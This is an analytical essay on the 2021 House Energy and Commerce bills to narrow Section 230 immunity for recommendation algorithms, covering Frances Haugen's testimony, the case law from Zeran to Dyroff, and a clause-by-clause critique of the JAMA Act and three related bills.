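# The 2021 House bills on algorithmic amplification and Frances Haugen's testimony

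## Section 230 and recommendation algorithms up to October 2021

In 2021 Democrats on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee backed four bills to narrow Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The best known, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act (JAMA Act), would have removed that protection for some personalized recommendations. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had given Congress internal company documents, was the lead witness at the December 1, 2021, hearing on the bills, none of which Congress passed.

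### A repair to one court decision

Section 230 goes back to a libel suit against Prodigy, an early online service. A user of one of its bulletin boards wrote that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island investment firm, had committed crimes, and the firm sued Prodigy. The outcome depended on whether defamation law treated Prodigy as a publisher or a distributor. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for a libel it didn't know about, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew. In 1995 a New York trial court ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it used technology and employees to delete posts it thought offensive or in bad taste, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2021). Under that reasoning, a service that deleted nothing would have had a better defense.

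Congress was then working on a telecommunications bill, and many members worried about children finding pornography online. The Senate adopted a plan by James Exon to punish people who sent indecent material. In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted to leave the job of protecting children to parents and the services themselves, but the Prodigy ruling penalized any service that tried. Congress passed both plans in 1996. The Supreme Court soon struck down two major parts of Exon's, but the Cox-Wyden amendment, now Section 230, survived. Judge Robert Katzmann recounted this history in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), a case about recommendations.

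Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, gives two protections. Subsection (c)(1) forbids treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and for supplying filtering tools. Most of the case law concerns subsection (c)(1), which has no good-faith condition. Neither subsection protects a platform for what it creates itself, since an "information content provider" is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The protections also do not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law.

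Courts have drawn a three-part test from (c)(1). A defendant has immunity if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information at issue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the test in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* in 2009 and was still using it in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Hardly anyone disputes that a social network meets the first condition, so the disputes are over the other two.

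Platforms usually raise immunity in a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the start. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the plaintiff generally has no right yet to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. A platform that wins therefore spends little and reveals nothing. Committee staff gave the example of Matthew Herrick, who sued the dating app Grindr after a fake profile sent hundreds of men to his home looking for sex and drugs; the courts dismissed his claims without considering their merits. If a platform loses immunity, the case continues, but the plaintiff must still show that the platform broke some other law and caused the harm.

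### How immunity came to cover recommendations

Nothing in (c)(1) mentions ranking or recommending. Courts got there by stages, beginning with the word "publisher".

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user of AOL's bulletin board advertised shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who ran a business from home on that number, got death threats. He told AOL, which said it would remove the post, but more posts appeared over the next four days. He argued that once AOL knew about the posts, it had a duty to delete them promptly, tell subscribers they were fake and screen for new ones. The Fourth Circuit rejected these arguments, holding that Section 230(c)(1) bars suits over a publisher's ordinary editorial decisions, such as whether to run, change, delay or remove content. It also held that distributor liability is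 a kind of publisher liability, so AOL was immune even after Zeran notified it. The judges worried that a service facing liability for each of millions of messages might restrict what people could post.

Whether Congress meant to go that far is disputed. Schnapper and Tolchin's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for the plaintiffs in *Force*, argued that (c)(1) was meant to fix one narrow problem in defamation law and that some courts had turned a limit on the word "publisher" into a general immunity. The petition conceded that neither "defamation" nor "libel" appears in the text. Katzmann also thought courts had stretched the law, but he wrote that "Congress grabbed a bazooka to swat the Stratton-Oakmont fly".

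Courts next considered who "develops" content. A fair-housing group sued Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from answers it had written, and then used those answers to steer their searches. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content and had no immunity for it. But the court also said that a platform does not develop content merely by offering "neutral tools" for posting or searching. It loses immunity only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

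That limit in *Roommates.com* proved more important than the holding, because courts relied on it when plaintiffs began to argue that a platform becomes a co-author of third-party content by sorting and promoting it. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit rejected a complaint from locksmiths that search engines turned the vague addresses of scam competitors into precise map pins, reasoning that the software treated scam and honest locksmiths alike. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning that year to recommendations on a forum where users discussed heroin (*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*).

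*Force v. Facebook*, also from 2019, raised the question most directly. The plaintiffs were victims, or relatives of victims, of five attacks in Israel by the Palestinian group Hamas between 2014 and 2016. They sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets Americans recover damages for international terrorism. They alleged that Hamas members had posted on Facebook and that Facebook's software had put those posts in the attackers' newsfeeds. They argued that Facebook was not immune because "matchmaking" between users and content was not publishing, and because Facebook helped develop Hamas's posts by making them more visible.

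Judge Christopher Droney, writing for the majority in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), rejected the arguments that Facebook's recommendations fell outside publishing and that its software helped develop the content. He reasoned that every publisher matches content with an audience. A website recommends an item by putting it on its homepage, and websites had long chosen what to show by a visitor's location or language. Facebook's software might make more and better matches, but withdrawing immunity from publishers for becoming good at publishing would turn the statute "upside down". It made no difference that a machine chose the matches. The software also did not develop the posts, because it left them unaltered and matched them to users by factors that applied equally to "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers". The plaintiffs had also alleged that Facebook chose its suggestions to keep people on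 the site as long as possible, but Droney considered this to be vigorous publishing.

Katzmann dissented on this point. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything you have written, decides that you would get along with another author, and calls you with her name, her photo and links to her books. Katzmann wrote that the acquaintance might be a matchmaker but would not be considered the publisher of her work. In his view, when Facebook suggested friends, groups and events, it went beyond publishing by sending its own message that you in particular would like them, and by building networks of real people. The duty not to give terrorists material support, he reasoned, would require Facebook to stop introducing them to one another, which it could do without deleting or editing any posts.

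The definitions in Section 230 give the majority some support, since they cover providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Congress evidently had some automated selection in mind. But the definitions establish who may claim protection, not which of a service's acts count as publishing. Katzmann's argument is strongest for friend suggestions, because the platform makes introductions that no user has asked for. It is weaker for a feed of posts, and he said in a footnote that the software that places content in the newsfeed would stay immune even on his reading. The dissent would therefore not have reached the kind of ranking that Haugen later attacked most, although it is often remembered as the case against immunity for algorithms. Removing immunity for that ranking would require a change to the statute, which Katzmann suggested that Congress consider. The Supreme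 Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Force v. Facebook Inc.* The Ninth Circuit ruled the same way as the majority in 2021 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which later reached the Supreme Court.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a suit by parents over Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which let users record how fast they were moving. A teenager had used it shortly before a car crash that killed him and his friends. The parents claimed that the company's unreasonable design encouraged speeding, and that claim did not depend on anything a user had published. The court said it had never promised absolute immunity for neutral tools. *Lemmon* is of limited help to plaintiffs in cases about recommendations, however, because a recommendation usually causes harm through the content recommended, while the filter was dangerous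 regardless of what anyone posted with it.

### The one time Congress narrowed the shield

By 2021 Congress had cut back the immunity once, in a 2018 law known as FOSTA or SESTA/FOSTA. The law lets trafficking victims sue a platform if its own conduct amounts to federal sex trafficking, and it allows some state prosecutions. It also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The penalties are heavier if five or more people are involved or if the operator recklessly disregards that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

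Prosecutors and victims hardly used the new provisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that by March 2021 the Justice Department had brought one case under the aggravated form of the new crime. It also found one civil suit for damages under the same section, which a court had dismissed. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee pointed out that the auditors had not exhaustively reviewed suits brought under FOSTA's separate amendment to Section 230. Critics said the law had made sex workers less safe, because websites that had carried their advertisements closed or shut them out, and they turned to more dangerous ways of working. Anyone proposing another exception in 2021 had to consider how few cases had been brought and the possible harm to people the law was not aimed at.

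### Haugen and engagement-based ranking

Haugen had worked since 2006 as a product manager at Google, Yelp, Pinterest and Facebook, mostly on search and recommendation systems. She had a degree in electrical and computer engineering and a Harvard MBA. In her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had been radicalized online. She led product work on civic misinformation there and later moved to counter-espionage. She took her complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and gave internal research and notes of executive briefings to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. Plaintiffs who lost on motions to dismiss had never reached the stage where they could demand such documents.

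On October 5, 2021, Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. Much of the hearing was about children on Instagram, but she kept returning to engagement-based ranking, which orders content by how likely users are to click, comment, share or keep watching. According to Rev's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), she explained that the software moves content that provokes an extreme reaction up because it is more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare. Those responses act as small rewards for the person who posted it, who then posts more. She said Facebook had confirmed that these rewards increase posting by experimenting on people who post. The additional posts lead to longer visits, during which users see more advertisements.

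In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Haugen said this measure counted a comment as meaningful even if it was bullying or hate speech. By her account, users told the company's researchers that the change had made Facebook less meaningful, and the media company BuzzFeed complained that some of its most successful content on Facebook was the content it was most ashamed of. Facebook staff also ran a test on Instagram that started with an interest in healthy recipes and soon led to recommendations of material promoting anorexia. The test showed that this could happen, but it did not measure how many teenagers follow such recommendations or how many of them become ill as a result.

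Facebook said that artificial intelligence would catch harmful content. Haugen replied that its systems caught 3 to 5% of hate speech, by the company's own figures, and would probably never catch more than 10 to 20%. She also testified that in April 2020 staff gave Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, a list of "soft interventions", changes that would slow the spread of content without deleting any. One was to remove a component of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which internal research had linked to hate speech, misinformation and incitement. He declined to remove it if that would lower the overall MSI figure, even in countries at risk of violence. When asked why, Haugen said she did not know for certain, but her best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on the figure.

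When Senator Jerry Moran asked which legal change Facebook would fear most, Haugen named Section 230. She said changing the law for user-generated content was complicated because companies have less control over what people post, but they "have a hundred percent control over their algorithms". She argued that a company should answer for choosing growth and virality over safety, so the immunity should not cover that choice. She had already told Senator John Thune that she thought Facebook would give up engagement-based ranking if the law made it responsible for its ranking decisions. She preferred feeds ordered mostly by time, and she distrusted proposals to let each user choose, because people might pick the more addictive feed.

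Haugen's argument is simple and persuaded many people, but it depends heavily on what "control" means. Facebook sets its software's goals but does not foresee each result, and Haugen herself told Senator Mike Lee that these systems learn biases nobody intended and are very hard to understand. A newspaper editor also has full control over the front page, which is why the majority in *Force* regarded such choices as publishing. Her argument is more convincing as a reason to amend Section 230 than as an interpretation of it.

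Haugen said in her written statement that changes to Section 230 "will not be sufficient", and she told the senators that such changes "alone" would not be enough. Her first priorities were access to Facebook's data for outside researchers and a federal agency whose staff could understand that data.

Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had testified to the same subcommittee the week before and said that the research on teenagers was "not a bombshell". During Haugen's testimony, the company's spokesman Andy Stone posted that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic from her work at Facebook". Senator Marsha Blackburn read the post aloud and invited him to testify under oath. Stone's point about Haugen's expertise was fair on child safety, and she had made it herself several times that day. She knew the studies because any employee could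 read them. His post did not address her account of ranking, a field in which she had spent most of her career.

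## What the four House bills would have changed

Ten days after Haugen's Senate testimony, Frank Pallone, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the JAMA Act with three other senior Democrats on the committee, Mike Doyle, Jan Schakowsky and Anna Eshoo. The committee considered it with three bills that members had introduced that spring. Only the JAMA Act and one of the older bills covered recommendation algorithms in general. Another covered software that targets paid advertisements, and the last did not mention algorithms.

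### The JAMA Act clause by clause

The *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* would have added one subsection to Section 230. A platform would have lost its (c)(1) immunity for a piece of third-party content if two conditions were met. The bill would not have changed (c)(2), which protects platforms when they remove material.

One condition was that the platform "knew or should have known" that it was making a personalized recommendation of the content, or "recklessly made" one. The other was that the recommendation "materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person". The injured person did not have to be the user who received the recommendation, so someone attacked by a radicalized user could also have relied on the clause.

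The bill defined a "personalized recommendation" as a material increase in the prominence of some information relative to other information, made with a personalized algorithm, meaning one that "relies on information specific to an individual". An algorithm was more or less any automated process that ranks or promotes information or changes its delivery or display. The definition covered posts as well as pages, groups and accounts, so the bill went further than Katzmann's dissent in *Force*, which would have left the newsfeed immune.

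A platform would have kept its immunity for recommendations made directly in response to a "user-specified search". Companies that supply other sites with infrastructure such as web hosting, domain registration, data storage and cybersecurity would also have kept their immunity. The bill exempted any service that, together with its subsidiaries and affiliates, had 5 million or fewer unique monthly visitors or users in at least three of the preceding 12 months. It would therefore have applied only to services that exceeded 5 million in at least ten of those months, which is a more generous exemption than the simple 5 million limit given in most summaries. The change covered only recommendations made more than 180 days after the bill became law, so platforms would have had about six months to alter their software.

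Supporters and reporters described the mental-state requirement as stricter than it was. The House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo said that the bill would apply when a platform "knowingly or recklessly" used an algorithm to recommend content that contributed to an injury. Axios, in *Congress vs. "the algorithm"*, and the Counter Extremism Project, in *CEP Statement On Section 230 Reform And The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms* (2021), used the same phrase. A reader would assume that the company had to know about a danger or ignore one, but "should have known" is the language of negligence and covers a company that did not know. More importantly, the company had to know only that it was making a personalized recommendation, which any company that builds a recommendation system knows. It did not have to know that the content was dangerous or that anyone might get hurt.

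The bill's official title repeats the construction, so it was not a slip in a single clause. Even if a court had read "recklessly" to require some awareness of risk, plaintiffs would not have needed to prove recklessness, because knowledge of the recommendation was enough.

### Wesley Greer's case under the bill

*Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the case about the heroin forum, is a good test of these clauses because it involved a death, a recommendation system and a dismissal. Judge Dorothy Nelson took the facts as the plaintiff alleged them.

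Wesley Greer became addicted to opioid painkillers after a sports injury, moved on to heroin, and relapsed after each of several attempts at rehabilitation. In August 2015, when he was 29, he searched Google for heroin and found Experience Project, a site where anonymous users joined groups with names like "I like dogs" and "I Love Heroin". He bought tokens that let him ask other users questions, and asked where to find heroin in Jacksonville, Florida. On August 17 the site emailed him that someone had posted an update. The reply came from Hugo Margenat-Castro, a dealer in Orlando. Greer called him, drove there from Georgia and bought what he thought was heroin. It contained fentanyl, and he died on August 19. Police had already arrested Margenat-Castro twice that year over drugs he sold through the site.

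Greer's mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, sued the site's operator, Ultimate Software, alleging that its software mined users' posts to infer their intentions and emotional state, then steered her son toward heroin groups and the dealer. The Ninth Circuit held that the company was immune. Nelson reasoned that recommendations and notifications are tools for passing on what other people write, and that Greer and Margenat-Castro had written everything at issue. Experience Project, unlike Roommates.com, gave its users a blank text box.

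If the JAMA Act had applied in 2015, the group recommendations would have counted as personalized, since the software based them on each user's posts. The email is harder to classify. The site sent such alerts to everyone active in a group, which looks more like a mailing list than a recommendation, but the alert depended on Greer's own activity, and the bill's definition of an algorithm was broad enough to cover a change in how information reaches someone.

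Dyroff would easily have met the mental-state requirement, without showing that the company had ever heard of Margenat-Castro. Proving material contribution would have been harder. Greer was looking for heroin before he found the site, and he wrote the question himself, so the company could argue that he would have found a dealer without its recommendations. But the company's email led him to this dealer. That would probably have been enough to survive a motion to dismiss, though perhaps not to win at trial.

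An exemption might not have protected the company either. It did not supply infrastructure to other sites, so it could not have used that exemption. The search exemption would have protected Google's results, but Greer had searched on Google, and on Experience Project he had asked other people a question. The bill did not define "user-specified search", so the company could have argued that its email answered one, but that argument would not have covered suggestions of groups he never asked for. It is also unclear whether the site was small enough to be exempt, because Nelson's opinion mentions millions of users and 67 million shared "experiences" over the site's life but gives no monthly count. The bill also did not specify which 12 months mattered. If a court had counted back from the lawsuit, the site on its own would have been exempt, because it had closed in April 2016 and the case reached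 federal court in 2017.

If Dyroff had overcome all of this, she would still have had to argue her case under California law. For negligence, she had to prove that the company owed her son a duty of care and caused his death by breaching it. The court had already found no such duty in a separate part of the opinion. In California, making someone's position worse creates an ordinary duty of care, but failing to help usually does not. Nelson held that the site's features worked the same way in every group and had not made Greer worse off, and added that no website could function if neutral features created a duty. Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge whose dismissal the Ninth Circuit upheld, had also found that a social network has no "special relationship" with its users that would oblige it to warn them. She wrote that she would probably also have found that Greer assumed the risk of buying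 from an anonymous dealer.

The company had not claimed immunity against the failure-to-warn claim, and won only because the courts found it had no duty to warn. So Dyroff would probably have lost even with the JAMA Act in force, and lost early, since whether a duty exists is a question of law for the judge. Another court might have decided that question differently. Beeler was predicting how California's highest court would rule on a point it had not addressed, and Nelson's reasoning about duty relied on the same idea of neutral tools that the bill rejected for immunity. But the bill did not require courts to recognize a duty.

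### The other three bills

Tom Malinowski and Eshoo introduced the *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021), H.R. 2154. It would have removed immunity for only three kinds of claim: conspiracy to interfere with civil rights, failure to prevent such a conspiracy, and injury from international terrorism. The plaintiffs in *Force* brought the last kind of claim. A platform would have lost immunity for such claims if it had used an algorithm to rank or recommend information "directly relevant to the claim". The bill added no mental-state requirement, and the algorithm did not have to be personalized.

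However, the bill made an exception for sorting that a reasonable user could understand just by looking at the display, such as ordering by date, alphabet, average rating or number of views. Publishing an explanation would not have been enough, because the user had to be able to understand the sorting without consulting the terms of service. The committee memo suggests otherwise when it says that a platform could regain its immunity by making its algorithm's operation "transparent". The bill also exempted search, infrastructure, and services with 10 million or fewer monthly users in at least three of the preceding 12 months.

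Eugene Volokh (2021), a UCLA law professor who analyzed the bills for the committee, expected H.R. 2154 to matter mainly for terrorism. A platform cannot be sure whether a post comes from Hamas or from someone exercising a constitutional right to praise Hamas, so he thought cautious companies would stop recommending both. He doubted that the conspiracy claim would have any effect, since a conspirator must share the criminal purpose and platforms rarely do. He thought the claim for failing to prevent a conspiracy could have an effect, because a platform that learned of suspicious material might have to stop recommending it or risk liability.

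Yvette Clarke's bill, H.R. 3184, dealt with paid advertising. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Civil Rights Modernization Act of 2021* (2021) would have stopped Section 230 from blocking civil-rights claims over the use of software to show an advertisement to a subset of users with a protected characteristic, such as race, age or disability. An example is a job advertisement that a platform showed only to younger people. The bill had no exemption for small services. Its definition of "civil rights law" also included laws against false or misleading election information intended to stop people from voting, or from voting for the candidate of their choice. Volokh considered that part potentially dangerous because platforms know little about most elections. He thought their safest course would be to run disputed political advertisements without any targeting.

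H.R. 3421, from Donald McEachin, Kathy Castor and Mike Levin, was the House version of the Senate's *SAFE TECH Act* and the broadest of the four bills. It would have limited immunity to third-party "speech" instead of "information", and removed it where a platform "accepted payment to make the speech available" or helped fund the speech. Platforms could no longer have used immunity to resist requests for court orders against material likely to cause irreparable harm. The bill would also have removed immunity for whole classes of lawsuit, including civil-rights, antitrust, stalking, human-rights and wrongful-death claims, whatever the size of the service.

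The payment clause would have covered much more than advertisements. Volokh pointed out that paid blog hosts such as WordPress accept money to make speech available, and that YouTube helps fund videos by sharing revenue with their creators. He also noted that the civil-rights clause covered any class that a state chose to protect. A state could therefore protect political ideology and let users sue over removed posts, a result the bill's Democratic sponsors are unlikely to have intended.

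Dyroff had brought a wrongful-death claim. The SAFE TECH Act would have removed the defendant's immunity from that claim without her having to argue about recommendations, monthly visitors or searches, though she would still have faced the ruling on duty. H.R. 2154 would not have helped her.

| Bill | What would remove immunity | Claims affected | Exemptions | Recommendation algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
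| H.R. 5596 (JAMA Act) | A personalized recommendation that materially contributes to serious injury | Any claim that meets the conditions | Search; infrastructure; 5 million or fewer monthly users in 3 of 12 months | Yes, if personalized |
| H.R. 2154 | Algorithmic ranking or recommendation of relevant information | Civil-rights conspiracy; international terrorism | Simple sorting; search; infrastructure; 10 million or fewer monthly users in 3 of 12 months | Yes |
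| H.R. 3184 | Targeting a paid advertisement at a protected group | Civil-rights and some election laws | None for size | Only for advertisements |
| H.R. 3421 (SAFE TECH Act) | Payment or funding for speech, or a listed type of claim | Civil rights, antitrust, stalking, wrongful death and others | None for size | No |

### Whether the criticisms fit the text

Most of the criticism was of the JAMA Act. The law professor Eric Goldman argued in *There Is No Bottom When It Comes to Section 230 Reform Proposals* that a mental-state requirement so easily met made no sense, and he was right. He also argued that such a requirement would destroy the main practical benefit of Section 230, because plaintiffs could allege the necessary knowledge and force the company into discovery. That objection applies better to the injury condition. Establishing whether YouTube knew that it recommended videos would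 take little discovery, but establishing whether a particular recommendation contributed to someone's breakdown would take a great deal.

The JAMA Act's injury condition also did not limit the type of lawsuit. H.R. 2154 listed the claims it affected, but a plaintiff could have used the JAMA Act for defamation or anything else that causes severe distress. Goldman and Volokh both made this point, and the bill's text supports them.

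Pallone (2021), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, answered that the four bills "do not impose liability on the platforms" and do not directly restrict content. This is accurate, though some critics wrote as if it were not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said that the JAMA Act would essentially make services liable when a user claimed harm from recommended content, but Greer's case shows how much more a plaintiff would still have needed in order to win. However, Pallone's answer does not address the cost of litigation, and a company may drop a feature to avoid lawsuits even if it expects to win them.

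In *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet*, Daniel Lyons (2021), a law professor at Boston College, supported that worry by comparing the bill to the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against automatic dialing. Lawyers stretched that law's vague definitions to cover newer kinds of calls and texts, including security codes, and lawsuits rose from 351 in 2010 to 4,638 in 2016, with an average payout of $6.6 million. The comparison is weakened by a difference between the laws: the telephone law gives people a right to sue, with fixed damages for each unlawful call, while the JAMA Act created no claim and no damages. But Lyons had good reason to call the bill's terms vague. It defined neither "materially contributed" nor "severe emotional injury", and its definition of a personalized algorithm left the hardest question unanswered.

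That question was what counts as "information specific to an individual". Goldman observed that a list of someone's friends is specific to that person, so a feed showing only friends' posts might lose immunity even if Facebook switched off its ranking software. A feed that used a person's location might lose it too. A judge might have found that showing people what they signed up for does not materially enhance its prominence. Still, H.R. 2154 expressly protected chronological sorting, while the JAMA Act, which Eshoo also sponsored, had no such clause. The omission is awkward because Haugen wanted Facebook to adopt a mostly chronological feed.

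The wording also undercut one argument for the bill. Roddy Lindsay, a former Facebook data scientist, told Axios that the bill would push companies to give users more control over what they see. But a preference that a user sets is also information specific to that user, as Lyons noted. Except for search, the bill did not protect companies that acted on it.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, had the opposite concern. She told Axios that companies would switch to algorithms aimed at groups, such as teenage girls or white supremacists, which might be just as harmful. Whether that would have worked depends on the same phrase, whose meaning the text does not settle. On the reading that covers friends-only feeds, targeting teenage girls would count as personalization, because it requires information about which users are teenage girls. On a narrower reading, Franks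 was right and Goldman's example fails.

EFF's objection to the bill's size limit is more convincing than its account of liability. It named the knitting site Ravelry, BoardGameGeek and exercise apps such as Strava as services that could lose protection, although all have far fewer resources than Facebook. The bill counted visitors as well as registered users, so a site with many casual visitors could exceed the limit, and Goldman added that it had no phase-in period for growing services. The risk of liability would have varied by service, since a recommended knitting pattern seldom injures anyone but a recommended running route on a dangerous road could.

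Volokh was less concerned with lawsuits than with what platforms would do to avoid them. The bill kept immunity for recommendations based on general popularity, so a platform might recommend Adele or Taylor Swift to a hip-hop fan. He also expected platforms to favor mainstream media, which are less likely to defame anyone and can afford to promise to cover a platform's legal costs. The push toward generic content follows directly from the bill's text, while the advantage for large media companies is a plausible prediction about business.

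The trade group NetChoice objected in *The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Acts of 2021 Act Does Not Achieve Its Desired Purpose* that platforms also use algorithms to limit the spread of bad content. This was the weakest of the criticisms, because the bill applied to raising the prominence of content and left (c)(2) in place for platforms that restrict material in good faith. Goldman thought companies might even evade the bill by demoting unwanted posts instead of promoting others. That might not have worked, because the bill measured prominence relative to other information, and demoting one post raises the rest.

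Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the bill because he wanted platforms' incentives to change. In the Counter Extremism Project statement he said, as Haugen had, that divisive content was profitable, and argued that only legislation would change those incentives. He had some evidence that voluntary efforts fell short. YouTube said in December 2019 that it had cut the time users spent watching recommended conspiracy videos and similar material by 70%. Farid and his colleagues examined eight million YouTube recommendations over 15 months and found that conspiracy videos were only 40% less common among them than when YouTube announced its measures. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the first measures viewing time and the second measures the share of recommendations, but YouTube was still recommending a good deal of the material.

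Farid's case is strongest for content that already gives someone grounds to sue, such as child sexual abuse material or posts selling illegal drugs and weapons. He said the bill would also address misinformation, but it would have done much less about that. Most conspiracy videos break no law, and a platform does not need immunity for recommending one if nobody has a valid claim against it.

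## The hearing of December 1, 2021, and the end of the bills

Doyle chaired the committee's Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, which held the hearing on the four bills. The committee had held six hearings on online platforms since 2018, and this was the first of two on legislation. According to The Verge's *Frances Haugen is kicking Congress into gear on 230 reform* (2021), Doyle told *The Washington Post* that day that his goal was "to start moving legislation forward".

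Haugen testified on the first panel, about the harm that platforms do, with Rashad Robinson of the racial-justice group Color of Change, James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Kara Frederick of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The second panel, about the bills themselves, consisted of Franks, Lyons, Volokh, Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, the victims' lawyer Carrie Goldberg, and Matt Wood of the advocacy group Free Press Action. Volokh and Lyons both criticized the bills' drafting. Volokh apologized for rushing his testimony, explaining that he had been invited only the day before.

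In his opening statement, Doyle told the stories of Wesley Greer and Matthew Herrick. He said the plaintiffs might not have won, but Section 230 had kept their cases from being tried. That is only partly true of Greer's case, since the company defeated the failure-to-warn claim without relying on immunity. Pallone also cited a new lawsuit against a video-chat site that had paired a young girl with a middle-aged man, who then blackmailed her into sexual performances.

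The JAMA Act probably would not have helped in any of these sympathetic cases. Greer's mother would still have faced the ruling on duty. Goldberg, who represented Herrick, said Grindr had more than three million users in 2018, so the app may have been small enough for the bill's exemption. If the video-chat site paired strangers at random, it made no personalized recommendation. The SAFE TECH Act, which had no size limit and covered stalking and harassment claims, would have been more useful to someone in Herrick's position.

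### What Haugen asked for

Haugen's prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), is about Facebook and names neither Section 230 nor any of the bills. She wrote that she had repeatedly seen the company's profits conflict with people's safety, and that management "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". She acknowledged that Facebook might not have caused all the problems she described, but said it had made them worse.

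The documents she had released supported some examples of this, such as Zuckerberg's reluctance to drop "downstream MSI". It is harder to establish that management "consistently" chose profit, since one employee sees only some of a company's decisions. Haugen's main request was for Congress to make the company share its data and to give outsiders the means to investigate and audit it. Scientists had been able to disprove tobacco companies' claim that filtered cigarettes were safer, she wrote, but nobody outside Facebook could test Facebook's claims in the same way. Without that ability, she wrote, no other effort would work. None of the four bills contained such a requirement.

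She also warned that Facebook wanted lawmakers to get stuck in a long debate over the "minutiae of different legislative approaches", and told them to avoid this. In person, however, she asked them to be careful with Section 230. Fight for the Future's *Facebook whistleblower urges caution around changing Section 230* (2021) has a transcript of her remarks. She urged members to consult human rights advocates about FOSTA, which she said had affected the safety of very vulnerable people and was "rarely used for its original purpose". She added that authoritarian governments could use reductions in platforms' legal protection to target dissidents.

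It is hard to follow both pieces of advice. FOSTA's critics objected to how websites reacted to its wording, and Congress can't look for that kind of problem in a new bill without debating its details.

Haugen supported the aim of the JAMA Act more clearly than its text. Marcy Gordon's Associated Press report, *House hearing on social media reform with Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021), described Haugen's idea of removing protection from harmful engagement-driven ranking as the thinking behind the bill, which is a fair account of its purpose. Haugen had argued for such a change in the Senate, and she told the House panel that "Facebook will not change until the incentives change", as FOX 35 Orlando's *Facebook whistleblower urges US lawmakers to 'act now' on social media laws* reported. But her written testimony did not endorse the bill, and in her remarks on Section 230 she asked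 for caution.

The bill's target also differed somewhat from Haugen's. She objected to ranking by engagement, while the bill removed immunity only for personalization, so a platform could still have ranked everyone's posts by total comments and shares. In October, Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, a business group whose partners include Facebook, had told The Washington Times (2021) that platforms might have to rely more on "viral engagement", which spreads bad content. He had an obvious interest in opposing the bill, but he was right that it still allowed ranking by engagement.

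Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that opposed the bills, presented Haugen's remarks as consistent with a warning letter from more than 70 human rights, civil liberties and LGBTQ+ organizations. Its director, Evan Greer, wanted Congress to pass a bill to study FOSTA's effects on public health before changing Section 230 again. The group also complained that the committee had invited no expert on FOSTA, which was reasonable given that the committee staff's own memo had described the criticism of the law. But Haugen had asked Congress to act soon as well as carefully, and the group's statement left out the first request.

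### What the other witnesses wanted

Goldberg complained that her clients could not sue at all. In *Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (2021), she wrote that more than 1,400 men came to Herrick's home and workplace over ten months. Grindr got about 50 complaints about the fake profiles and sent only automatic replies. Herrick's former partner also used Scruff, a smaller dating app, which deleted the fake profiles and blocked him. Goldberg sued Grindr for defective product design and avoided any claim about the words in the profiles, but the courts still found the company immune.

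Goldberg also described K.M., who was 11 when a man she met on Instagram blackmailed her into sending him sexual images. He took over her account. Instagram blocked him from posting the images publicly, but he was able to send them by direct message to people she knew. Goldberg said she judged any reform by whether it would vindicate K.M. The JAMA Act probably would not have, since a direct message is not a recommendation. It might have applied if Instagram's software had introduced the two, but Goldberg did not say how they met there.

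Her own proposals did not depend on algorithms. She wanted to remove immunity from platforms that purposefully facilitate or solicit crimes, are willfully blind to them, know of injurious conduct, or ignore a court order. She also wanted exceptions to immunity for the worst conduct and injuries, including child sexual exploitation, terrorism, cyberstalking and wrongful death. She argued that lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies had revealed internal documents, while the public knew about technology companies only from their own reports and the occasional whistleblower. On this view, reducing immunity would have provided some of the transparency that Haugen wanted, but only about the companies sued and the subjects of the lawsuits.

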